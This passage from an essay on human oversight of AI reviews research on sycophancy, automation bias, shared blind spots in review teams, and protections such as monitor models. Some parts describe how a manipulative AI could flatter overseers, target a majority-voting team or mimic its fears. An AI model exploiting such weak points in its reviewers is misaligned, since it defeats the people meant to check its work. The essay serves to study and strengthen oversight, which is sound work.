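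Flattery does more damage when the chatbot bases its information on the user's own theory. Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), asked people to find a hidden rule behind number sequences with a chatbot's help. An unmodified GPT model behaved much like one told to confirm the user's guess. It offered examples that fitted the guess, and people became very sure of their guess on little evidence. People did better with random sequences that followed the true rule, because some of these contradicted their guess.

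The arithmetic shows why good reasoning isn't enough. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that her rule is right, and an example that fits it is four times as likely to turn up if the rule is true as if it is false. After three such examples, the odds in favour of her rule should be:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%

But if the chatbot chose the examples *because* they fitted her rule, she would have seen them whether or not it was true. They are not evidence for the rule, so she should still be at 50%. Her calculation was correct, but she treated selected examples as a fair sample. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can likewise spiral into false beliefs with a sycophantic AI. Even a tester who reasons well could make the same mistake if she asks a model for examples of the failure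 she already suspects.

### Checking answers that are usually right

Overseers often have to judge answers from a system they know is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated that situation with difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after questioning a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI. They could partly tell good answers from bad. Someone who began 50% confident in the AI's answer would on average have moved to about 82% when it was right and about 69% when it was wrong. Questioning the chatbot should have exposed its wrong answers, but on average it made people more confident in them.

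People in the second study had more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. On average, research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and paying them for correct answers didn't prevent this. The researchers suggest that people treated evidence for any of the AI's claims as evidence for its conclusion. For example, a legal argument can cite three real rules and misapply the last one, so a reader who checks only that the rules exist would become more confident without noticing the error.

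After their research, the freelancers were correct about 74% of the time. Ten other people who saw no AI answers scored 73%. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two did very badly. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern would make sense if seeing the AI's answer first pulls both good and bad researchers towards the AI's accuracy.

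Professional experience did not predict who did well. This is weak evidence that expertise is useless, because only 16 participants had medical experience, 10 had legal experience and 3 had learned an invented language. The analysis also measured the effect of medical experience across all the questions together, so if a nurse did better on surgery but no better on contract law or Lojban, the average would hide much of her advantage.

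Recchia and colleagues then looked again at a more hopeful study. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people working with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that careful questioning of the model had helped. Recchia's team offers a simpler explanation for the factual questions, which is that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers, the model is right 75% of the time, and their knowledge is unrelated. She would then score:

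0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%

She beats the model by five points even though she can't spot any flaws in its reasoning. Her contribution shrinks as the model learns what she knows. If the model were right 98% of the time, the same strategy would give her 98.4%, a gain of only 0.4 points.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In Bowman's data, people who got a factual question right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got it wrong. This would happen if they had either known the answer or quickly accepted the model's. But it could also happen because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't fit the reading-comprehension questions, where the length of the conversation made no difference.

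Other research supports the broader point that what matters is how much people know compared with the system. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments. People and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where the people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, which found that judges were more inclined to agree with a stronger AI adviser, so they did worse when it argued for the wrong answer. An expert whose knowledge protects her from being misled by today's model may therefore be less protected against a stronger one.

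### Radiologists and other specialists

Research on medical advice shows more clearly how specialists cope with a faulty system. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
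|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but almost none when they were right. A hospital that compared its radiologists while they used a reliable system might therefore conclude that seniority added nothing. Even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody had argued with them or praised them, so their errors look like automation bias rather than the result of persuasion or flattery.

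In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 265 doctors advice about chest X-rays, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it had the AI label, while doctors with less training in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice still made both groups less accurate, whichever label it had. Being sceptical of AI did not stop people from following it, as with the flattered users in Cheng's experiments.

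Other studies find that experts give too little weight to advice from machines. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts for their work gave such advice less weight than the public did, and were less accurate as a result. In a 2023 experiment with 180 radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that access to an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave too little weight to its predictions relative to their own judgement.

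The same expert can reject good AI advice and accept bad advice. Suppose a specialist disagrees with an AI in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them and she is right in 30. If she can't tell these cases apart and accepts the AI's answer half the time, she will wrongly reject it in 35 cases and wrongly accept it in 15. A researcher studying wasted advice would call her stubborn, while one studying automation bias would call her too trusting. Telling her to trust the AI less would reduce the wrong acceptances but increase the wrong rejections. She would do better if she could recognise the kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

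An expert's stubbornness protects her only when the system disagrees with her. If the system supports her first opinion, she has little reason to discount what it says. Rathje's participants regarded flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If specialists react the same way, an expert who prides herself on overruling machines could be hard to persuade but still easily misled by a system that agrees with her.

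## Experiments on groups: which teams resist a shared weakness

When a system agrees with a specialist and misleads her, a colleague who reviews the same work may still notice the error. How much the colleague helps depends on how often the two reviewers make the same mistakes and on what happens when only one of them objects.

### Five reviewers and one blind spot

Suppose five overseers each approve a faulty piece of work 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority approves it whenever exactly three, four or five of them do. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chances are:

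exactly three approve: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² ≈ 5.12%

exactly four approve: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 0.64%

all five approve: 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

a majority approves: 5.12% + 0.64% + 0.03% ≈ 5.8%

Now suppose that 15 of each person's 20 percentage points come from a shared weakness. In 15% of cases, the work plays on a belief that all five hold, and it fools them together. In the other 85%, each of them errs independently about 5.9% of the time, which keeps everyone's own error rate at 20% (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 ≈ 0.20). At that rate, three or more of them err independently in only about 0.2% of cases:

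a majority approves: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.002 ≈ 15.2%

Four extra reviewers lower the risk from 20% to 15.0%, the share of cases in which all five approve. Adding a hundred more who hold the same belief would not bring it below 15%.

In the next case, three members share one weakness and two share another, and each weakness independently comes into play in 15% of cases. All five now approve in 2.3% of cases, almost always because both weaknesses operate at once (0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%). But a majority approves in 17.3% of cases. This happens whenever the weakness of the three comes into play (15%), when only the weakness of the two does and at least one of the three makes an independent mistake (about 2.1%), or when neither does but enough members make independent mistakes (0.1%).

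Under majority voting, the split team does slightly worse than the uniform one, because it has two weaknesses and the larger group can approve the work by itself. Splitting a team into two groups helps only if the smaller group can block a decision. Splitting the team into groups of two, two and one, each with a different weakness, would lower the error rate under majority voting to about 10%, because no group would be a majority.

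Blocking has a price. If each overseer wrongly objects to 5% of sound work and any one of them can block it, the team stops 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of sound work. Requiring two objections is a much better bargain here:

| Work passes if | Faulty work passed, independent errors | Faulty work passed, one shared weakness | Faulty work passed, split three and two | Sound work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
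| A majority approves | 5.8% | 15.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| At most one person objects | 0.7% | 15.0% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Nobody objects | 0.03% | 15.0% | 2.3% | 22.6% |

*Invented numbers. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent.*

The two-objection rule works because the smaller group has two members. A lone outsider would need a member of the larger group to object too.

A manipulator who knows that the team votes by majority needs to study only the three. If everyone must agree, it has to appeal to both beliefs at once, and a report that flatters one side may annoy the other. A unanimity rule gives less protection if the system can privately tell each reviewer something different.

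The calculation also assumes that reviewers decide separately and don't give in to pressure. People in real teams talk to each other, and experiments have tested how this affects their decisions.

### Prices in mixed and uniform markets

The best-known evidence that people check each other less in a uniform group comes from artificial stock markets. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) had 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America trade for real money in 30 markets of six. They randomly assigned people to markets made up entirely of the locally dominant ethnic group or to markets with at least one minority trader. Everyone received the information needed to value the stocks and took a pricing test alone before trading. The traders saw one another in a waiting room, then traded anonymously from separate cubicles.

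Prices matched the true values 58% better in the mixed markets, although the two sets of traders had done equally well on the test. In the uniform markets, prices were often less accurate than the answers the same people had given alone. Traders there accepted more offers, especially inflated ones. Levine and colleagues conclude that people assume others of their own ethnicity are behaving sensibly, and so examine those people's decisions less. Evan Apfelbaum, one of the researchers, says in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the paper is more about the dangers of uniformity than the virtues of diversity.

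Traders' errors were more alike in the uniform markets. This result is the most relevant to a shared weakness, but it is less certain because the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ .07).

Varma objects in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles* that all the uniform markets consisted of the dominant group. Without a market made up only of minority traders, the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of having minority traders present. The proposed explanation is also a little strained, because traders didn't know who had made any offer. In a market with a single minority trader, they would have had to become warier of all offers, even though most came from the majority.

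Other findings from this kind of experiment have mostly failed to replicate. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, retested claims from four prominent studies with 1,544 new participants. Only 3 of the 14 originally significant results held up, and the average effect was 2.9% of its original size. The study by Levine's team was not among the four, but one of the failed results also concerned group composition. Eckel and Füllbrunn (2015), in *Thar SHE Blows?*, had linked a larger share of women traders to smaller bubbles, and the new data showed no such link. The 58% improvement found in 30 markets should therefore be heavily discounted until somebody reproduces it.

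### Better discussions and the same verdicts

Mock juries are closer to a review team, since members discuss evidence and must reach a decision. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Sommers showed 29 six-person juries a video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white and two Black members. He chose two because a single dissenter is more likely to keep quiet or give in, which is also a reason to put more than one outsider on a review team.

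The mixed juries discussed more facts of the case (30.5 on average, against 25.9) and made fewer factual errors (4.1 against 7.3), even though they talked for longer. They also left fewer errors uncorrected. White jurors accounted for most of these differences. They raised more facts and made fewer mistakes when they sat on mixed juries, and they were less inclined to convict even before the discussion began.

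In all five all-white juries where someone mentioned racism, another member objected that it wasn't relevant. This happened in only two of the nine mixed juries where the subject came up. A reviewer who questions a belief her whole team holds might meet a similar response.

Sommers could not tell whether the mixed juries decided better, because only one of the 29 juries convicted and nobody could say which verdict was right. He favours the explanation that white jurors took more care because they worried about seeming prejudiced. If so, the benefit might not appear when a mixed team reviews code, where nobody's prejudice is in question.

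A later experiment, which Bergold describes and published with Margaret Kovera in 2022, did vary the strength of the evidence. In it, 433 people watched either a stronger or a weaker case and then deliberated. The mixed juries reasoned at a higher level, analysing the credibility of the evidence, while the other juries tended to repeat the evidence. But both kinds of jury reached verdicts that fitted the strength of the case, so the better reasoning made no difference to the outcome. The cases may have been too easy to show a difference. Better discussion may matter only when the evidence is misleading, as it would be with a manipulative AI system, but these experiments did not test that.

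Minority members may also change people's minds without changing the group's decision. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* describes an analysis of mock juries by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and colleagues. Several thousand Americans, in groups of six, decided how severely to punish a company for an injury. People of colour generally preferred harsher punishments. The more people of colour a jury had, the harsher the punishments all its members privately favoured after the first round of discussion. But the verdicts of mixed juries were no harsher than those of all-white juries.

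These juries had to be unanimous, so every member had a veto, but the veto didn't give the minority much influence. White jurors with unusual opinions moved the verdict towards their own view more successfully than jurors of colour who differed from the group just as much.

A veto may be more useful to an overseer than to these jurors. A juror who held out could prevent a verdict, but she couldn't get the punishment she wanted without persuading the others. An overseer who refuses to approve a model gets what she wants, as long as the model stays unreleased while the team disagrees. But if the release goes ahead on schedule unless everyone agrees to stop it, the unanimity rule works against her.

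### Real and assigned disagreement

Differences of background may matter less than differences of opinion. Researchers study such differences with a *hidden profile*, a problem in which each member of a group has some facts that the others lack. The facts they all share point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining what its members know. Reviewers who each see part of an AI agent's work are in much the same position.

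Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. Where members held different facts, the results depended heavily on what they thought before they met:

| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
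| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best one | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best one | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The groups in the middle row did better even though every member began with a wrong answer. They talked more about all the candidates, including the best one, which several of the groups that agreed never discussed. In one group that agreed, the members exchanged no facts. They stated their preferences and chose the candidate they all liked. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way disagreement.

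Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. Disagreement did not reliably prevent wrong choices, since three quarters of the groups in the middle row still chose wrongly. The advantage over groups that agreed was only just statistically significant (p = .044).

It also contradicts the first study of the question. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups given facts meant to divide them solved 12% of hidden profiles, compared with 24% for groups given facts meant to unite them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that giving people different facts is an unreliable way to make them disagree. Their experiment arranged the disagreement more directly, so it is the better test, but the 1985 result is a reason not to take the exact percentages too seriously.

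An outsider can improve a group without disagreeing or knowing anything new. Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009) describes an experiment by Katherine Phillips and colleagues with members of American fraternities and sororities. About five minutes into solving a problem, each group received a newcomer from either the same house or a rival one. Groups with a newcomer from a rival house were more likely to find the right answer, though these newcomers did not necessarily ask harder questions or bring new information. Phillips suggests that an existing member who agreed with an outsider worked harder to justify his view, so that his friends would not associate him with the outsider.

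The groups misjudged how well they were doing. Those with a newcomer from their own house thought they had worked together well but were less likely to be right. *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, a working paper on the same research, reports that people who sided with a newcomer from their own group felt supported by others but performed worse than those who didn't. A safety team that picks new members by how smoothly they fit in may be choosing badly, and its members' satisfaction won't reveal the problem.

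Teams without a real dissenter often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, thinks this is a poor substitute. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her experiment comparing the two. Each participant exchanged views about a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written beforehand. One of these people disagreed, and her arguments were word for word the same whether she supposedly held that view or the experimenter had supposedly asked her to play devil's advocate.

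In that study, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. A second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who really held the view she argued. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a sincere challenger helps people break from a unanimous majority even if the challenger is wrong.

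However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that found devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions. The findings are compatible if an assigned critic is better than none but worse than a sincere one. The technique's structure may also help, whoever plays the critic. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with having a group debate two opposing plans. Across 25 groups, those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

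A red-teamer is also an assigned critic, but she has an advantage over Nemeth's devil's advocates because she can show her colleagues a dangerous answer the model gave her. That evidence is just as good even if she privately thinks the model is safe. Her sincerity matters more when the team then argues about whether the failure is serious enough to delay a release.

### Whom to put on the team

A team made up only of specialists will usually have the lowest individual error rates, but its members are also more likely to have trained on the same methods and to trust the same tests. An outsider can be much less accurate than the specialists and still help. In the calculation above, five specialists share a weakness. If one of them is replaced by someone who misses half of all faults, but whose misses are unrelated to theirs, and any member can block the work, the share of faulty work that gets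 through falls from 15.0% to about 7.5%. However, the team may also reject much more sound work. If the outsider wrongly objects to 20% of sound work, the team will stop about 35% of it instead of 22.6%.

Under other rules, adding less skilled people can do harm. In *Diversity in Cognitive Ability Enlarges Mispricing in Experimental Asset Markets*, Hanaki, Akiyama and colleagues (2017) divided people into high and low scorers on a test of abstract reasoning. They then set up markets of six people, with all high scorers, all low scorers, or three of each. The asset they traded paid a fixed amount in every period, so working out its value was simple arithmetic. Prices strayed further from that value in the mixed markets than in markets of only high or only low scorers. Telling people who was in their market made no significant difference.

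This result is compatible with that of Levine's team, because ethnicity and skill are different kinds of variety. But it suggests that not every kind is useful. Markets also have no veto. Anyone's mistaken bid can affect the price, and a skilled trader may join a bubble because she expects others to keep buying. An outsider on a review team would probably help most by giving a separate verdict, with the power to send work back, instead of having her opinion averaged with the others'.

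Mixing ideologies should help where people's errors are biased in opposite directions. In the tests of political reasoning described earlier, people were more accurate when the right answer suited their side, so opponents would tend to get different questions wrong. A model also gains less from flattering one side during training when the panel is mixed.

The largest study of politically mixed teams, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017), tested whether Wikipedia editors from opposing sides write better articles together. The researchers estimated the politics of more than 600,000 contributors from how often each had edited liberal or conservative articles (UChicago News, *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*). They then compared the spread of views behind 232,000 pages with Wikipedia's six-level rating of article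 quality. Pages with a wider spread had higher ratings.

Editors choose which pages to work on, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from random assignment. Contentious subjects may attract both a wide range of editors and the most careful ones. The researchers also inferred people's politics from their editing, but someone who often edits conservative articles may do so to dispute them.

James Evans, one of the researchers, told UChicago News that the arrangement works because editors can appeal to shared guidelines. Without such rules, he expects shorter conversations, less collaboration and lower quality. This reliance on shared rules is a problem for AI safety, where people often disagree about what counts as evidence that a model is safe. Two factions that accept different tests could block each other indefinitely without finding more faults.

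The case for including someone trained in deception rests mainly on histories such as Project Alpha, in which two young magicians fooled a physicist's laboratory for years, rather than on group experiments. The surveys in which knowing about a particular scam protected people better than general financial knowledge did also support it somewhat. A magician or fraud investigator probably misses different things from a machine learning researcher, and the calculation suggests that this difference would help a team considerably. But she would probably need a technical colleague to tell her which odd results are ordinary bugs, and the team would have to let her change how it runs its tests, not just comment on the results.

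Another approach is to ask experts for partial judgments instead of an overall verdict. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that a cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but can still say that it isn't a heart disease. In their scheme, each multiple-choice question goes to one randomly chosen specialist, who confirms or rules out the single option she is responsible for.

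Ruling out wrong options is enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. A correct answer never matches an option that a specialist has rightly ruled out. With *K* options, a wrong answer matches it in one case out of *K* − 1 on average. If *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, then:

accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

If there are four options and a system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Each ruling gives less information than a full answer, so in this example the researchers would need about 3.9 times as many rulings as full answers to estimate accuracy equally precisely.

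The specialist answers a question about her own field and doesn't need to see what the AI system said, so the system gets no chance to flatter her or anchor her on its own answer. The scheme's designers don't emphasise this advantage. However, each question goes to only one specialist, so nobody else is there to notice if she is wrong.

Yin and colleagues tested the method by generating the specialists' rulings from existing answer keys, and these simulated specialists never made a mistake. The researchers leave biased answers and overlapping fields to later work. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers. The researchers suggest using it for debugging, with each engineer saying whether a fault comes from her component. Everyone could then miss a fault that arises only when two sound components interact, because each engineer would truthfully say that her own part works.

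### How alike AI safety staff are

Some critics think the people who work on AI safety have too much in common. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, that the field grew out of effective altruism and related movements concerned with human extinction and the far future. In their view, its career advice, web forums and prize competitions keep reinforcing the same ideas. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in a 2023 editorial in *Science* that technologists alone should not decide which risks count.

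These arguments are about where the field's ideas come from and who has a say in them. They don't measure whether people in the field make the same mistakes when they review a model, and AI companies publish little about the backgrounds or politics of their reviewers.

Some similarity among overseers is hard to avoid, because people who think AI is harmless rarely apply for jobs preventing disasters. It may even be useful, since a team whose members all fear AI would probably err toward caution, raising too many alarms and approving too little. But a system could still win such a team's trust by seeming to share its fears, much as fraudsters have prayed with religious victims to gain their trust.

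Defenders can also point out that people in the field disagree about a great deal. The eight researchers in Levy and colleagues' survey did, though eight is a very small sample. Overseers as a whole are also more varied than safety researchers. That variety helps more with training than with release decisions, which far fewer people make.

Background is an uncertain guide to shared weaknesses. Two graduates of the same university may notice different faults, while two people from different continents may both trust a flawed test because they learned it from the same paper. A company could check for shared weaknesses directly by giving its reviewers the same set of planted faults and counting how often they miss the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults and their errors are independent, the faults that both miss should be about 4% of the total. If that figure is 15%, the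 second reviewer adds very little, even if their backgrounds differ.

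## Trials of warnings, training and other protections

A company can plant faults to learn which errors its reviewers share. A reviewer who has just missed a planted fault will also find it harder to believe that she misses nothing. Researchers have tested lessons of this kind, and simpler warnings, mostly on consumers. Three other protections change what the overseer sees instead of what she believes about herself. She can keep information about herself from the system, reach a verdict before reading its arguments, or have a second AI monitor the first.

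### Learning from being fooled

In 2002 Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues published *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, three experiments on teaching students to resist advertisements that use fake authorities. The lesson explained how a real expert on a product differs from someone who only looks like one. Afterwards, students found the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and found honest ones with real experts more persuasive. In the second experiment, the effect appeared days later, outside the laboratory. In the third, students rated a deceptive advertisement and were then told that if they had found it even slightly convincing, it had fooled them. This worked better than just telling students they could be fooled.

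The bias blind spot may explain why. People can agree with a general warning without applying it to themselves, but this is harder to do with their own mistake. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement* (2011) describes a similar result for advertisements that claim a product is about to run out.

Judging an advertisement is very different from approving an AI agent's code, and the students had no professional reputation to protect. An expert whose colleagues hear that she missed a planted fault might become defensive instead of careful. A company could reduce that risk by telling her the result in private.

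### How long warnings last

Susanne Scheibe and colleagues tested warnings on people who had already fallen for telephone scams. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes how elderly volunteers phoned these people to warn them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called with a bogus offer to help them get a government grant for a fee of $279. Few trials of any protection have been as realistic, because the participants had little reason to suspect a test. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* notes that the team chose them without asking for their consent.

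People who had been warned about either the same scam or a different one were less likely to accept the offer without hesitation. A warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks, not at four. A warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks, though it led more people to accept sceptically. The earlier surveys suggested that knowing about a particular scam protects people best, but this trial suggests that they may need reminding of it within a month.

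Fraud education also wears off. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, gave about 2,000 American adults a three-minute video, the same material as text, or nothing. The material covered five sales techniques, including false urgency and promises of enormous returns. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in fraudulent and genuine offers, on a scale from 1 to 10:

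| Group | Frauds, straight after | Genuine offer, straight after | Frauds, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No education | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Both, three months apart | | | 5.2 |

*Average willingness to invest. People in the last row saw the text or video at the start and the other one three months later.*

Immediately after the lesson, people's liking for the frauds had fallen much more than their liking for the genuine offer, so they had learned to tell the two apart. Six months later, the effect had disappeared in people who saw only one lesson, and about a quarter of it remained in those who saw both. Even people who saw both lessons still preferred the frauds to the genuine offers (5.2 against 4.6). No group had only the three-month lesson, so it is unclear whether the second lesson helped because it repeated the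 first or just because it was more recent.

Financially literate people benefited most at six months, which is a hopeful sign for efforts to train experts. But none of the five techniques involved praising the buyer's expertise, so the trial can't show whether a short lesson protects people from flattery.

### Training against AI persuasion

Warnings about AI can also work quickly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a language model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that these models can have goals other than accuracy and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

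Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people played a language model and chose its outputs at each stage of training. People who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of complying with a persuasive chatbot than people who watched a video about the history of AI. For example, 32.4% of the video group agreed to pay a chatbot that asked for money without giving any particular cause. With 42% lower odds, that figure would be about 22%. No real money changed hands, and with 274 participants the overall result was only just statistically significant (p = .045).

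Neither team retested people weeks or months later. Fraud education wore off within six months, so these effects will probably fade too.

Few of these trials measured both confidence and skill, so they can't show whether training raises one more than the other. Fan and colleagues came closest, with a tutorial that raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. A team that feels better prepared after a course may therefore be wrong about how well protected it is. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which is a proposal rather than a trial, recommends that people experience AI failures instead of only reading about them. This fits Sagarin's results and would give an employer a record of what people can do.

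The trials had mixed results on whether training makes people distrust sound advice. Sagarin's students became more receptive to honest advertisements, while Burke's participants became slightly less interested in a genuine investment, though only at first. People trained by Fan's team were also less likely to give to a children's charity when a chatbot asked. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but all of their chatbots were trying to persuade, so the study couldn't test whether people would also discount a balanced one. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 experiments in which training against misinformation made people more discerning without making them distrust everything.

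### Keeping the overseer's details from the system

A model can't tailor an answer to information it doesn't have, so an overseer could use a neutral account name, switch off stored profiles and withhold her opinion until the model has answered.

The case for hiding information about an overseer from the model is mostly inferred from tests of sycophancy. In those tests, users' stated opinions swayed models a great deal, stored profiles swayed them less, and claims of expertise hardly swayed them at all. An overseer should therefore hide her views first and her profile second, and may gain little by hiding her job title. But the tests measured how often models agreed with people, not whether anyone then approved bad work.

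In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on people's decisions more directly. They had 120 people make decisions with chatbots, some of which were secretly trying to manipulate them. In half of the manipulative conversations, the chatbot had a profile of the person's personality scores and experience with programming, chatbots and investing. With the profile, the manipulator's success rate was 20 points higher in one scenario, 19 points lower in another and about the same in the other two, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

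This is weak evidence that hiding information is useless. Each scenario had only about 30 manipulative conversations with a profile and 30 without, so differences of 20 points could easily arise by chance. Even with all four scenarios combined, the experiment could easily have missed a 7-point effect, the amount by which stored profiles raised inappropriate agreement in the earlier tests. Wachowiak's team also found no clear effect in thousands of simulated conversations, but the targets were language models. The profiles also left out people's opinions and professional standing, which matter most for appeals to self-image.

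Withholding information about the overseer from the AI requires almost no resources, but it is hard to do completely. An agent working on a company's code can read names in the change history, and a long conversation reveals much about how someone thinks. The overseer also loses honest tailoring, such as explanations at the right technical level.

### Deciding before reading the AI's case

Forensic laboratories have a method called *sequential unmasking* for keeping irrelevant information from influencing a judgement. A fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before she sees the suspect's print. A colleague holds back facts that have nothing to do with fingerprints, such as a confession. In 2015, Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a version that also limits how far the examiner can revise her first analysis after seeing the suspect's print.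 Holding back irrelevant facts or limiting revisions would have made it harder for the Madrid story to sway the examiners in Dror's earlier experiment.

Someone reviewing an AI agent's code could examine the changes, run the tests and record a verdict before reading the agent's account of its work. She would learn last which colleagues had approved the changes. She should also not mention her first verdict in any conversation with the agent.

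The evidence for sequential unmasking comes mainly from experiments in which irrelevant information swayed examiners. Researchers have done much less to measure whether laboratories that adopt it make fewer mistakes.

Medical studies have tested a simpler protection, which is to have experts decide before they see the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment before seeing an AI's suggestion. The rate of automation bias, defined as wrong advice overturning a correct assessment, was about 7%. But the pathologists were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted them, including correct ones, so deciding first may protect experts from bad advice partly by making them less willing to change their minds.

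In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 82% on diagnostic cases when they made their own assessment before consulting an AI and 85% when they consulted the AI first. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, so making an assessment first may do little harm to accuracy when the AI is helpful. The trial is weaker evidence about a manipulative AI, because an average over mostly useful advice would hide any protection against bad advice.

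Other research is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe experiments in which making people commit to a judgement, or wait for the AI's answer, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. They also cite a study in which three such methods failed when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

### A second AI that warns the user

Wachowiak's experiment mainly tested a "warden", a second language model that reads the user's conversation with a chatbot and privately advises the user when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block or change the chatbot's messages. Participants chose whom to hire, how much file access to give a coding agent, which fund to invest in and which strategy to present to a board. Each participant had a manipulative chatbot for two of these decisions and an honest one for the other two.

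The manipulative chatbots got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced their success by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. The reduction for hiring was 19 points and could have been due to chance. But people with an honest chatbot made the right decision 8.6 points less often when they had a warden.

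Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often systems try to manipulate people. Suppose an overseer makes 1,000 decisions with an AI, and it tries to manipulate her in 10 of them. At the rates in the experiment, a warden would have these effects:

bad decisions prevented: 10 × 0.35 = 3.5

good decisions spoiled: 990 × 0.086 ≈ 85

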